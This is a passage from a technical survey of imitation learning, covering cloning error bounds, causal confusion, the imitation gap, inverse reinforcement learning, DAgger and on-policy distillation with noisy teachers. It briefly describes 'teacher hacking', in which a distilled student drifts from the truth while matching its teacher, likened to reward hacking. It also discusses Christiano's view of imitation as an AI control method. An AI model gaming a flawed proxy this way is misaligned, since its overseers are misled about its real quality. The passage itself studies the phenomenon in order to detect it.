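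The proof treats each run as a whole. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert take the same actions and so face the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever is in control, so recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. A disagreement lowers the run's total reward by at most R. Minimising the log loss chooses the policy under which the recorded runs are most probable, and standard results on this kind of estimation show that the chance of a disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

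The loss of 37 steps in the earlier example is still correct for a learner with ε = 0.01, which makes at least one error in 63% of its 100-step runs. But the theorem limits the chance of making at least one error in a run, and with enough recordings that chance is small, however long the run is. The average error rate per step doesn't have to fall as runs get longer, because the errors can cluster in a few runs.

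The result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The steps share parameters. If each step has its own rule, ln|Π| grows with the horizon.
- The total reward has a fixed limit. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, though no longer to its square.
- The expert is deterministic. With an expert that acts partly at random, the loss may shrink only with the square root of n, and if every step carries a reward, the number of runs needed can again grow with H².

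Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with learners that had the same network design as their experts. A longer horizon didn't noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. In that task, longer sequences required a more complex expert, so the set of policies had to grow too.

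All of these losses are relative to the expert's own reward, and the theorem doesn't require the expert to be any good.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

A small model that learns from a large one will often violate the first assumption. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They compare policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over runs, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

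Even with unlimited data, log-loss cloning may not find the best policy the learner could represent. The policy it finds can be farther from the expert than the best one, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the horizon. For example, if the best policy were at a distance of 0.0001 and the horizon were 1,000 tokens, the trained learner could be at a distance of around 0.1.

The factor has no limit in the worst case, because the log loss is infinite if the learner gives zero probability to a single recorded action. A policy that matches the expert almost everywhere but rules out one rare action would score worse than a mediocre policy that rules out nothing. In distillation, where the expert's probabilities are available, Rohatgi and colleagues limit this penalty by mixing a small share of the expert's probability into the learner's before taking the logarithm. With this change,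 the factor grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

They also prove that no objective made up of separate losses for each step can avoid that growth. A method that compares whole runs can avoid it, but requires too much computation for realistic models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better for one simple class of models.

These are worst-case results. In the construction behind the limit on step-by-step objectives, the best available policy is only 2^(−H) from the expert, which is negligible unless the run is very short. The theory shows that distillation into a smaller model can amplify small misfits, but not how often it does.

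### Causal confusion

A learner can also predict the expert's actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame in which the expert is braking, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the expert's actions very well. On the road, a learner following this rule never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes. It drives towards a pedestrian without slowing down, an error the expert never made.

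The cue is useful in the recordings because the expert's previous action causes both the light and, usually, more braking. Once the learner is in control, its own actions determine whether the light is on, so the cue is no longer useful.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's inputs in several standard control tasks and video games. Learners given this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than learners without it but scored fewer points when they played.

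Other researchers found the same pattern in a driving simulation. One learner saw the car's recent path and the current view, while another saw only the current view.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

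De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. But the variation in collisions is large, and the original experiment didn't test which cue the learner was using. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on this case and identifies the expert's previous action as the misleading cue.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the light is on whenever the brake is pressed in all of them. De Haan and colleagues instead train a learner that can work with any subset of the inputs (10 inputs have 1,024 subsets), and then search for the right subset. They either ask the expert what it would do where the candidate policies disagree, or run the policies and compare their rewards.

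*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting situation to find inputs that the learner should ignore, without further questions to the expert or a reward. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human experts were looking, on the assumption that people tend to look at what matters for their decision.

### The imitation gap

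Copying can also fail when the expert acts on information that the learner lacks. This is the opposite of causal confusion, in which the learner has an input it should ignore. Developers often give the expert extra information on purpose. For example, a navigation program may read the full map while the robot it trains has only a camera. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly a learner can perform when it copies such an expert.

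In one example, an agent faces several doors. The first needs a code and always gives a reward of 1. One of the others gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and the door that gives 2 changes at random each round. The expert knows which door that is and opens it, so it gets 2 every time. A learner without this knowledge would do best to find out the code and open the first door.

But the expert never opens the first door. In the recordings, its choices appear to be spread evenly over the other doors, so the learner picks each of those equally often. Although the expert made no mistakes in this task and the learner copied it as well as it could, with four doors in all the learner picks the good one only a third of the time and earns an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. With ten doors, it averages about −1.56.

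Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging is general. If several situations look the same to the learner, the best it can do by imitation is to average the expert's action probabilities over them. Extra demonstrations only make the average more precise.

A second example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert can see the goal and walks straight to it, but the learner sees only the squares next to it. The learner should choose a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. If it imitates the expert, it learns to step left or right at random, because the expert went each way half the time. When the goal is 10 squares from the start, the expert needs 10 steps, the search averages 19, and the imitator averages about 91.

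A reward could correct the learner, but it might come too late. Once the learner has copied the expert at the doors, it rarely tries the first door, and it would have to find a long code by chance. Weihs and colleagues therefore have the learner imitate only where it can reproduce the expert's choice, and learn from reward elsewhere.

### Teacher hacking

In language models, long training on a fixed set of recordings can cause errors beyond those that come from the situations the learner reaches, the policies it can represent or the information it has. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training that brings the student closer to the teacher but further from the truth, which the teacher only approximates. The name comes from reward hacking, in which a model raises its score on a flawed measure of quality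 without getting better.

To detect this, researchers need to know the ground truth, which is usually unavailable for open-ended text. Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, an oracle with 3 billion parameters, as the ground truth. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million parameters, the student had 250 million, and the task was to summarise news articles.

The oracle wrote summaries of 25,000 articles, and both the teacher and the student trained on them. The teacher then wrote one summary for each of 200,000 articles. The student trained on this fixed set for 50 epochs (complete passes), learning to match the teacher's full probability distribution for each token. Throughout, the researchers used new articles to measure the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

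The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, which is the sign of teacher hacking. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data but not on new data, because the student was still getting closer to the teacher on articles it had never seen. The damage was modest in this run, since the distance from the oracle stayed within about one unit of 19.

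Teacher hacking disappeared when the teacher wrote new summaries for every batch, and also when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities. Students trained on this fresh text ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle than the student trained on fixed data. That student had therefore copied its teacher poorly rather than too closely, and its errors were not simply the teacher's.

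To find out what was wrong with the fixed data, Tiapkin and colleagues varied its diversity but kept its size the same. They used half as many articles with two summaries each, or a fifth as many with five each. The student's training loss and its distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. When they kept all the articles and collected two or three summaries of each, the student moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

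A plausible explanation is that each summary is only one sample of what the teacher might have written. A student that sees the same samples 50 times can reduce its loss by fitting their accidental features, while new samples vary too much for that to work. The experiments support the role of diversity but don't isolate this mechanism.

Developers can avoid the problem by stopping early, since one to three epochs did no harm. They can also watch for it without an oracle by plotting the learner's distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales. The plot was a straight line when training used fresh text, and teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

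The experiment is a limited test of inherited blind spots. The teacher's flaws were whatever it had failed to learn from the oracle, so the researchers had no known error to trace into the student. Distance from the oracle also doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate.

Static data can limit a student even without teacher hacking. In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026), language-model agents stopped improving after two epochs on fixed teacher data. Agents did better when the teacher continued from states the agents had reached themselves, scoring 13 points higher in the last of a series of environments.

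However, fresh text from the student can become repetitive, as *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes. Given repetitive text, the teacher predicts more repetition, so the two models agree even though the student's reasoning is no better. Repeating a phrase sixteen times reduced the KL divergence between them by a factor of 63.

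## Apprenticeship learning: inferring the expert's goal

A learner can also try to infer the expert's goal and then pursue it. Suppose a driver heading to the station misses a turn. A learner that copies a recording of the drive may miss the turn too, but one that has inferred the destination can take the turn, because the driver made a mistake in carrying out the plan, not in choosing the goal.

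Apprenticeship learning, in the sense used here, first infers a reward from the expert's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a policy that earns a lot of that reward. This method can mistake the expert's blind spots for preferences. If a driver misses the same turn every morning, the learner may conclude that the driver likes the longer route.

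### Features, weights and value

Rewards are hard to write down, even for people who know the task well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. It is much easier to list what matters, such as collisions, lane and distance to the next car, than to decide how much weight to give each.

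They therefore describe each situation s by k features, φ₁(s) to φₖ(s), each between 0 and 1, and assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The designer chooses the features, and the weights are unknown. Rewards that come later count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1, so with γ = 0.9 a collision ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now. The feature expectations of a policy π are the average discounted totals of its features:

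μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's value, its average discounted reward, is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under any weights, even if they never take the same action. The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings.

### The loop

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

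1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each run and sticks with it. If the true weights w also have length at most 1, then

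| w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert) | ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

So the learner's value is close to the expert's whatever the true weights are. The loop doesn't have to find those weights and may end with quite different ones. If the reward also depends on something not in the feature list, the learner can do worse than the expert by an amount proportional to the missing part.

In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, this method needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied actions. Abbeel and Ng also drove a simulated car in five styles, for two minutes each. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many other cars as possible. The demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learner about 13%, and the weights behind the learned policy rewarded collisions. The method has no built-in penalty for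 collisions, so it learned this style as readily as a careful one.

### Matching a needless collision

Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that, under this guarantee, the learner will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly".

One example is a driving task with two features, speed and safety, where safety is the share of time without a collision. The figures below are feature expectations, rescaled from 0 to 1.

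| Driver | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| expert | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| cautious | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| brisk | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| reckless | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The learner can drive in the last three ways or mix them. Brisk driving is both faster and safer than the expert's, so the expert's collisions are needless.

Suppose the loop starts from brisk. The expert is slower and crashes more, so the weights that most favour the expert are negative for both features. The best policy under those weights is cautious, because it is slow. The collection now holds two policies that never crash, and a mixture of them can match the expert's speed. Only the collisions still set the expert apart, so the next weights are 0 for speed and −1 for safety, and the best policy under them is reckless. Driving cautiously in half the runs, briskly in a quarter and recklessly in a quarter now matches the expert's figures exactly, so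 the margin is zero and the loop stops.

The learner started with a policy better than the expert's and finished by crashing on purpose to match the expert's record.

Abbeel and Ng also let a person inspect the collected policies and choose one, as they did in the driving experiment. Here a sensible person would choose brisk, but the improvement would then come from the person's judgement, which is an independent check, rather than from the demonstrations.

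### Playing against the worst possible weights

Syed and Schapire put some of that judgement into the algorithm. They define every feature so that more of it is better, and restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The task becomes a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

v* = max over policies, min over weights, of [ w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert) ]

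The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert. The learner therefore maximises its smallest lead over the expert. In the driving example, the smallest lead is −0.2 for cautious, −0.3 for reckless, 0 for the mixture that matches the expert and +0.1 for brisk. No mixture does better than brisk, since safety cannot rise above 1.0, so brisk solves the game. It removes the collisions and beats the expert by at least 0.1 under any permitted weights.

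With many features, the algorithm starts from equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. In theory v* is never negative, so apart from estimation error the learner does at least as well as the expert.

Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator, with one expert who drove fast and ignored collisions and another who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

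| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| matching the fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| game, with the fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| matching the bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| game, with the bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| game, with no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert seems to have contributed nothing, since the learner drove much the same way without an expert. The fast expert did influence the learner. A learner that slowed down to avoid every collision would have done worse than this expert if only speed had counted, which probably explains why half the collisions remained. Knowing the signs removes an error only as far as the learner can correct it without doing worse on the other features.

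The designer has to supply each feature's sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. A designer who isn't sure can include both the feature and its negative, but then any lead over the expert on one is an equal deficit on the other. The best lead the learner can guarantee is therefore zero, and it goes back to mimicking the expert.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can list the features, but somebody can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and J is the total over a run. Training adjusts the network so that

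P(run j is better than run i) = exp(Jⱼ) / ( exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ) )

is high whenever run j ranks above run i. If the totals are 3 and 2, for instance, the probability is 0.73. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so it tends to treat their faults as correct behavior. T-REX needs a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration optimal, but it couldn't explain those differences.

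Suppose three accident-free drives have speeds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, ranked from worst to best. The network could learn to reward speed, and the learner could then drive at 0.8. This works only if the ranking is mostly right and if more of whatever improved the higher-ranked drives would also improve on the best one. If none of the drives was fast enough to cause a crash, the learned reward might favour reckless driving too. The ranking also cannot reveal an error that all the drives share to the same degree.

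On several Atari games and simulated robot tasks, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues took the robot demonstrations from successive stages of one agent's training, ranked them by their true rewards, and used only the worse ones. These conditions were favourable because the ranking was accurate and the demonstrations differed mainly in skill. The method also worked when the rankings were quite noisy, and when they simply followed a novice's improvement over time.

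### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX, introduced by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, needs no human rankings. It first trains a clone of the demonstrator by behaviour cloning, then runs the clone on the task with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions. It ranks the runs from least to most noise and passes this ranking to T-REX. Whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably good, and whatever becomes more common is probably bad.

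D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise means worse performance. The four-action example violates both assumptions. A clone of that reference earns 0.31, while a random policy earns 0.625, so adding noise improves performance and D-REX's ranking is backwards. Noise makes the usual and faulty actions less frequent, so D-REX would rate both as good. The usual action's probability drops the most, from 0.60 to 0.25, so the learner would probably settle on it and earn 0.50. That beats the reference, but D-REX would rate the two best actions, rare and absent, as bad because noise makes them more frequent.

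A policy that is competent overall can still be worse than random at one kind of decision, and a blind spot causes harm in those decisions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. It adds that both methods finalize the reward before the learner starts practising, which can cause problems in situations that were not in the demonstrations.

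Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations:

best possible value − value of the demonstrations > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and d measures how far the learner's feature expectations are from those of the best policy. If a step can earn at most 1 and e is 0.05, the demonstrator must fall more than 10% short of the maximum for the guarantee to hold, even when d is zero. Beating a poor demonstrator is therefore easier to guarantee than beating a good one. The learner may still do better than the demonstrator when the condition fails, but without a guarantee.

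### Inferring students' goals from tutoring logs

Students who use a tutoring program are imperfect demonstrators with their own goals. In a program that taught probability at an American university, students chose before most problems whether to solve the problem alone, work on it with the tutor or read a worked example. Some wanted to learn as much as possible, while others may have wanted to finish quickly.

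*A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called EM-EDM to try to separate these goals. The method starts with several randomly chosen strategies and estimates how likely each one is to have produced each student's choices. It then retrains every strategy on the students who fit it best, and repeats both steps. Of 128 students in two semesters, the researchers kept the 53 whose test results had improved most or stayed high, and treated their choices as near-optimal.

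On students held out from training, EM-EDM predicted 79.5% of the choices correctly. EDM, which assumes everyone has the same goal, predicted 73.7%, and behaviour cloning 35.4%, close to chance for three options. When the training data came from one semester and the test data from the next, EM-EDM scored 74.5% and EDM 66.9%. Two policies trained by reinforcement learning on far more students scored below 40%. They were trained to make choices that improve learning, which may differ from the choices students make, so their low scores don't show that they teach badly.

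EM-EDM assigns each student one goal for all of training. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) introduced HALIDE, which lets goals change along the way. HALIDE cuts each student's log into stretches, groups stretches that seem to follow the same strategy, infers a reward from them, and uses that reward to improve the cuts in the next round.

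HALIDE also learns from weaker students, but gives their choices less weight. The weight depends on learning gain, which is the improvement from pretest to post-test divided by the square root of the room for improvement. At a sensitivity setting of 1, a student one standard deviation above the average gain would get a weight of 0.73, and a student one standard deviation below it would get 0.27.

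The data covered 244 students in five semesters, 94 of them with high gains. The methods had to predict choices in a later semester.

| Method | Students used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour cloning | high-gain | 43.4% |
| EDM | high-gain | 67.3% |
| EDM | all | 70.5% |
| THEMES, HALIDE's predecessor | high-gain | 72.4% |
| HALIDE with equal weights | all | 69.8% |
| HALIDE | all | 77.6% |

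Islam and colleagues conclude that imperfect demonstrations help only if the learner knows their relative quality. The last three rows fit this conclusion. EDM fits it less well because it improved when it received everyone's data without weights. The accuracies had standard deviations of 7 to 9 percentage points across the four test rounds, so most of these gaps are uncertain.

Accuracy here means agreement with what students chose. Nobody has tested whether a tutor that followed HALIDE's strategies would teach better. Learning gain provides an independent check, but a coarse one, because it gives all of a student's actions the same weight. If a student learned a lot despite a bad habit, the habit also gets a high weight.

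### When an error looks like a preference

A student who always picks the worked example may want to finish the course quickly, or may want to learn and wrongly believe that reading is the best way. The logs look the same in both cases, but a tutor should respond differently to each.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that connects them. Take a driver who brakes too late at one particular junction:

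| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
| safety | well, except for misjudging distances at this junction |
| to do exactly what the driver does, late braking included | perfectly |
| nothing | by acting this way whatever the goal |
| danger | by doing what would suit the opposite goal, with the same misjudgement |

All four descriptions predict the same actions in every situation, so we can't distinguish them by watching the driver for longer or on other roads. Whatever policy the learner adopts, there is in principle some reward under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

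Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that this preference doesn't help. The second and third rows need only a few lines on top of a program that reproduces the behaviour, while the first has to spell out the driver's real goals and biases. The fourth is about as long as the first. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

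Feature matching avoids the problem because its guarantee holds under every weighted sum of the features, so the learner doesn't need to know which one the expert had in mind. For the same reason, it can't improve on the expert. To do better, a learner has to treat some of the expert's behaviour as mistaken, and the behaviour itself doesn't show which part is.

### Adding assumptions or evidence

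One reply is to assume a model of how people err. The most common is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value), so people rarely make errors that lose much value. This model suits occasional slips but gives wrong values when people repeat the same error. In the four-action example, it would infer that the faulty action is worth ln(0.60/0.39), or 0.43, less than the usual one, which is close to the true difference of 0.5. But it would treat errors of omission as strong dislikes, inferring that the rare action is worth 4.09 less than the usual one, when it is really worth 0.5 more, and that the absent action is infinitely bad.

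Other researchers model particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that estimates people's preferences together with their short-sightedness or their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. More recent work tries to learn the planner itself, partly from examples and partly by assuming that it is nearly rational. These approaches can correct the kinds of blind spot that someone thought to include. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest building on how often people agree about when somebody else is being irrational. They take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone.

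The other reply is to collect more evidence about preferences. Brown and colleagues accept that observed behaviour is not enough to identify a reward, but argue that rankings narrow the possibilities. In their analysis, each random comparison halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven would rule out about 99% of it. They concede that these random comparisons, which must be correct under the true reward, aren't available in practice.

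A person who can't see an error while driving may also miss it when ranking drives. T-REX therefore relies on people being better judges than performers, which is often reasonable, since many people can recognise good driving that they couldn't manage themselves. D-REX lacks even this support because its automatic rankings add no evidence about what the demonstrator wants, only the assumption that noise makes performance worse.

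### Mimicry as capability grows

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has considered apprenticeship learning as a way to keep powerful AI systems under control, and prefers the cautious version, in which the system imitates the expert. He would not rely on inferred values to judge a policy very different from anything the expert does. An imitator can learn complicated goals and is unlikely to work against its user, but its performance may lag. Christiano worries that apprenticeship learning will limit more capable systems to what a human can demonstrate, whereas the usual worry about AI control methods is that systems will stop behaving as intended as they become more capable.

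Imitation can also waste abilities a learner already has. Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Abbeel and Ng's loop may then settle on a reward for collecting stars, because that distinguishes the human's play from the learner's. The learner keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

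In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes solving this by having the human adapt. The human always completes the task but tries to make it look like the AI's work. The AI tries to look like the human, and a second AI system guesses which is which. In the video game, the human would notice that collecting stars distinguishes them from the learner and stop doing it. The learner could then imitate the rest of the human's play.

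If the human adjusts the demonstrations to what the AI can do, the AI can learn only what both can do in the same way. For example, if one can only walk and the other can only crawl, the AI won't learn to move at all. Christiano suggests giving the human AI assistants, so that the demonstrations improve as the assistants do, though he is unsure how often this would work. With or without assistants, the adjustment means that the reference is no longer frozen. It makes the demonstrations easier to copy but doesn't correct an error that the human has never noticed.

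## Correcting the learner on its own attempts

A learner trained to copy recordings of an expert driver doesn't see how to recover from its own mistakes. One remedy is to let the learner drive, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each. This changes the situations in which the expert gives guidance but not the expert's policy, whereas Christiano's human demonstrator adapts to the learner.

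### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the standard method in 2011 under the name DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy on the task and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, retrain the learner on the whole pool, and go back to step 2.

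The expert's answers serve only as labels. If the learner steers left where the expert would have steered right, the car goes left, and the expert then labels the situations that follow. Pooling the data from every round keeps the learner able to handle situations that its earlier versions reached.

How much the learner can lose depends on the cost of a single mistake. Let ε be the average probability per step that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Over a run of H steps,

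expected loss ≤ u · ε · H.

To see why, we can start with a run that the expert controls throughout and hand it over to the learner one step at a time, beginning with step 1. Each handover lets the learner choose one more action, in a situation that it reached by itself. If it chooses a different action from the expert, the change makes the run worse by at most u. After H handovers, the learner controls the whole run.

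With 100 steps, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, the learner loses at most 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2 steps' worth of reward. The cloned learner, with the same horizon and error rate but no way to recover, lost about 37. Doubling the length of the run doubles DAgger's bound to 4 but quadruples the bound for copying. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as H, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

A clone may disagree with the expert in 1% of the recorded situations but in far more of those it reaches on its own. DAgger trains on the situations the learner reaches, so it can lower the disagreement rate in those situations, provided the learner can represent a policy that fits all the pooled data. As with cloning, the loss is measured relative to the expert's own reward.

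### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The learner writes a complete response, and the frozen teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, use the following grade for each token:

grade = ln( teacher's probability of the token / learner's probability of the token )

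Both probabilities depend on the prompt and everything the learner has written so far. Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely. The average grade over the learner's own tokens is the negative reverse KL divergence, so raising it brings the learner closer to the teacher. In this basic form, training gives no extra reward for a correct final answer.

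Suppose a learner in the four-action example plays each action with probability 0.25.

| Action | Teacher's probability | Grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 0.60 | +0.88 | 0.5 |
| faulty | 0.39 | +0.44 | 0 |
| rare | 0.01 | −3.22 | 1 |
| absent | 0 | −∞ | 1 |

This learner earns 0.625 on average, but the grades push it towards a perfect copy of the reference, which earns 0.31. Developers often limit extreme grades. For instance, *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) keeps them between −1 and 1. With that limit, the two best actions, rare and absent, would both get −1, so the grades would still discourage them.

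In a version closer to DAgger, the teacher generates a next token after each prefix of the learner's text, and the learner trains to predict that token. This minimises forward KL instead, which changes how the teacher's rare errors pass to the learner.

### A noisy expert

Foster and colleagues proved that cloning a consistent expert can take the same number of recordings however long the run is. In practice, though, on-policy distillation often beats cloning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer noise in the expert as an explanation. Their model contains a clean expert π*, but the learner has access only to a disturbed version of it:

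π_η = (1 − η) · π* + η · ν

At each step, the expert follows its clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from the noise distribution ν. The learner's goal is to do as well as the clean expert.

It is hard to identify the clean expert from recordings because a slip changes everything that follows it. Sriraman and colleagues prove this with a task like a corridor of H steps. At every step before the last, one action leads onwards and any slip leads to a dead end. Two candidate policies agree until the last step, where one plays A and the other plays B. Only recordings that reach the last step can show which is the clean expert, and a fraction (1 − η)^(H−1) of recordings get that far. With 10% noise (η = 0.1), that is about one in 175 for a 50-step corridor and one in 34,000 for a 100-step corridor.

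A learner that walks the corridor itself reaches the last step every time, because both candidates agree on every earlier step. The noise now affects the expert's answers but not the learner's route. At the last step, a noisy answer is equally likely to be A or B, so the expert's answer is right 95% of the time. A majority vote over five answers would be right 99.9% of the time.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from recordings needs a number of runs that grows like (1 − η)^(−H), where η is the noise rate and H is the number of steps per run. For their on-policy algorithm, NAIL, the number grows at most like H²/(1 − η)². With 10% noise, going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the bound for recordings by about 194 and the bound for NAIL by 4. The gap matters only when slips are likely within a single run. With 0.1% noise and 100 steps, the exponential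 factor is only about 1.1.

NAIL keeps a weight for every candidate policy. In each round it runs the weighted mixture and queries the noisy expert for an action at every step. It then adds the noise to each candidate's policy and raises the weights of the candidates that best predict the expert's answers. Adding the noise requires knowing both η and ν.

If the learner doesn't know how noise changes the expert's answers, it may be unable to identify the expert's clean policy. Suppose an expert plays A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Its clean policy might be to always play A, with noise replacing A by B in 20% of cases, or it might be to play B 11% of the time, with 10% noise accounting for the rest. Both would produce the same mix of answers, so collecting more of them wouldn't help the learner tell which policy is the clean one.

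For unknown noise, Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the clean expert is deterministic and that the noise is limited. They require α(1 + ρ) < 1, where α bounds the noise rate and ρ bounds the probability that the noise gives any single action. The clean action has a probability of at least 1 − α and any other action at most αρ, which the condition makes smaller than 1 − α. The clean action is therefore always the expert's most frequent answer, and a second algorithm, NAILGUN, can find it in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the horizon.

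### Why slips disappear and blind spots remain

Asking the expert again corrects a slip, because the expert usually gives the right answer, but with a blind spot the usual answer may be wrong. A reference with no information about the roadworks recommends the closed road with or without noise. The closed road is then the clean answer in the theorem's sense. Further questions only make the learner more certain of it, and the learner gets no reward that could reveal the mistake.

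A blind spot can still disappear if it is a minority habit. In the four-action example, we can treat "always usual" as the clean policy and the other actions as noise. Then α is 0.40 and ρ is 0.975, which satisfies the condition. NAILGUN would settle on usual, the most frequent action, as does a clone that only minimises mismatches. It would still never choose rare or absent, so the errors of omission remain.

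Training on the learner's own attempts can even pass on blind spots that never appeared in the demonstrations. The reference policy may give bad corrections in situations it doesn't reach when it acts on its own, and the learner receives those corrections only if its attempts lead to such situations.

### Tests with noisy teachers

In their first experiment, Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and write out every running total. The clean expert was almost always right. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of drawing each token at random from the seven digits, and after its first wrong total it drew every later token at random. Only about 3 in 1,000 of its recordings were free of errors.

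The researchers compared cloning with a standard and a modified form of on-policy distillation, each in a forward-KL and a reverse-KL version. In the standard form, the student samples tokens according to their probabilities, so it makes its own mistakes. In the modified form, based on NAIL, the student always outputs its most probable token (greedy decoding).

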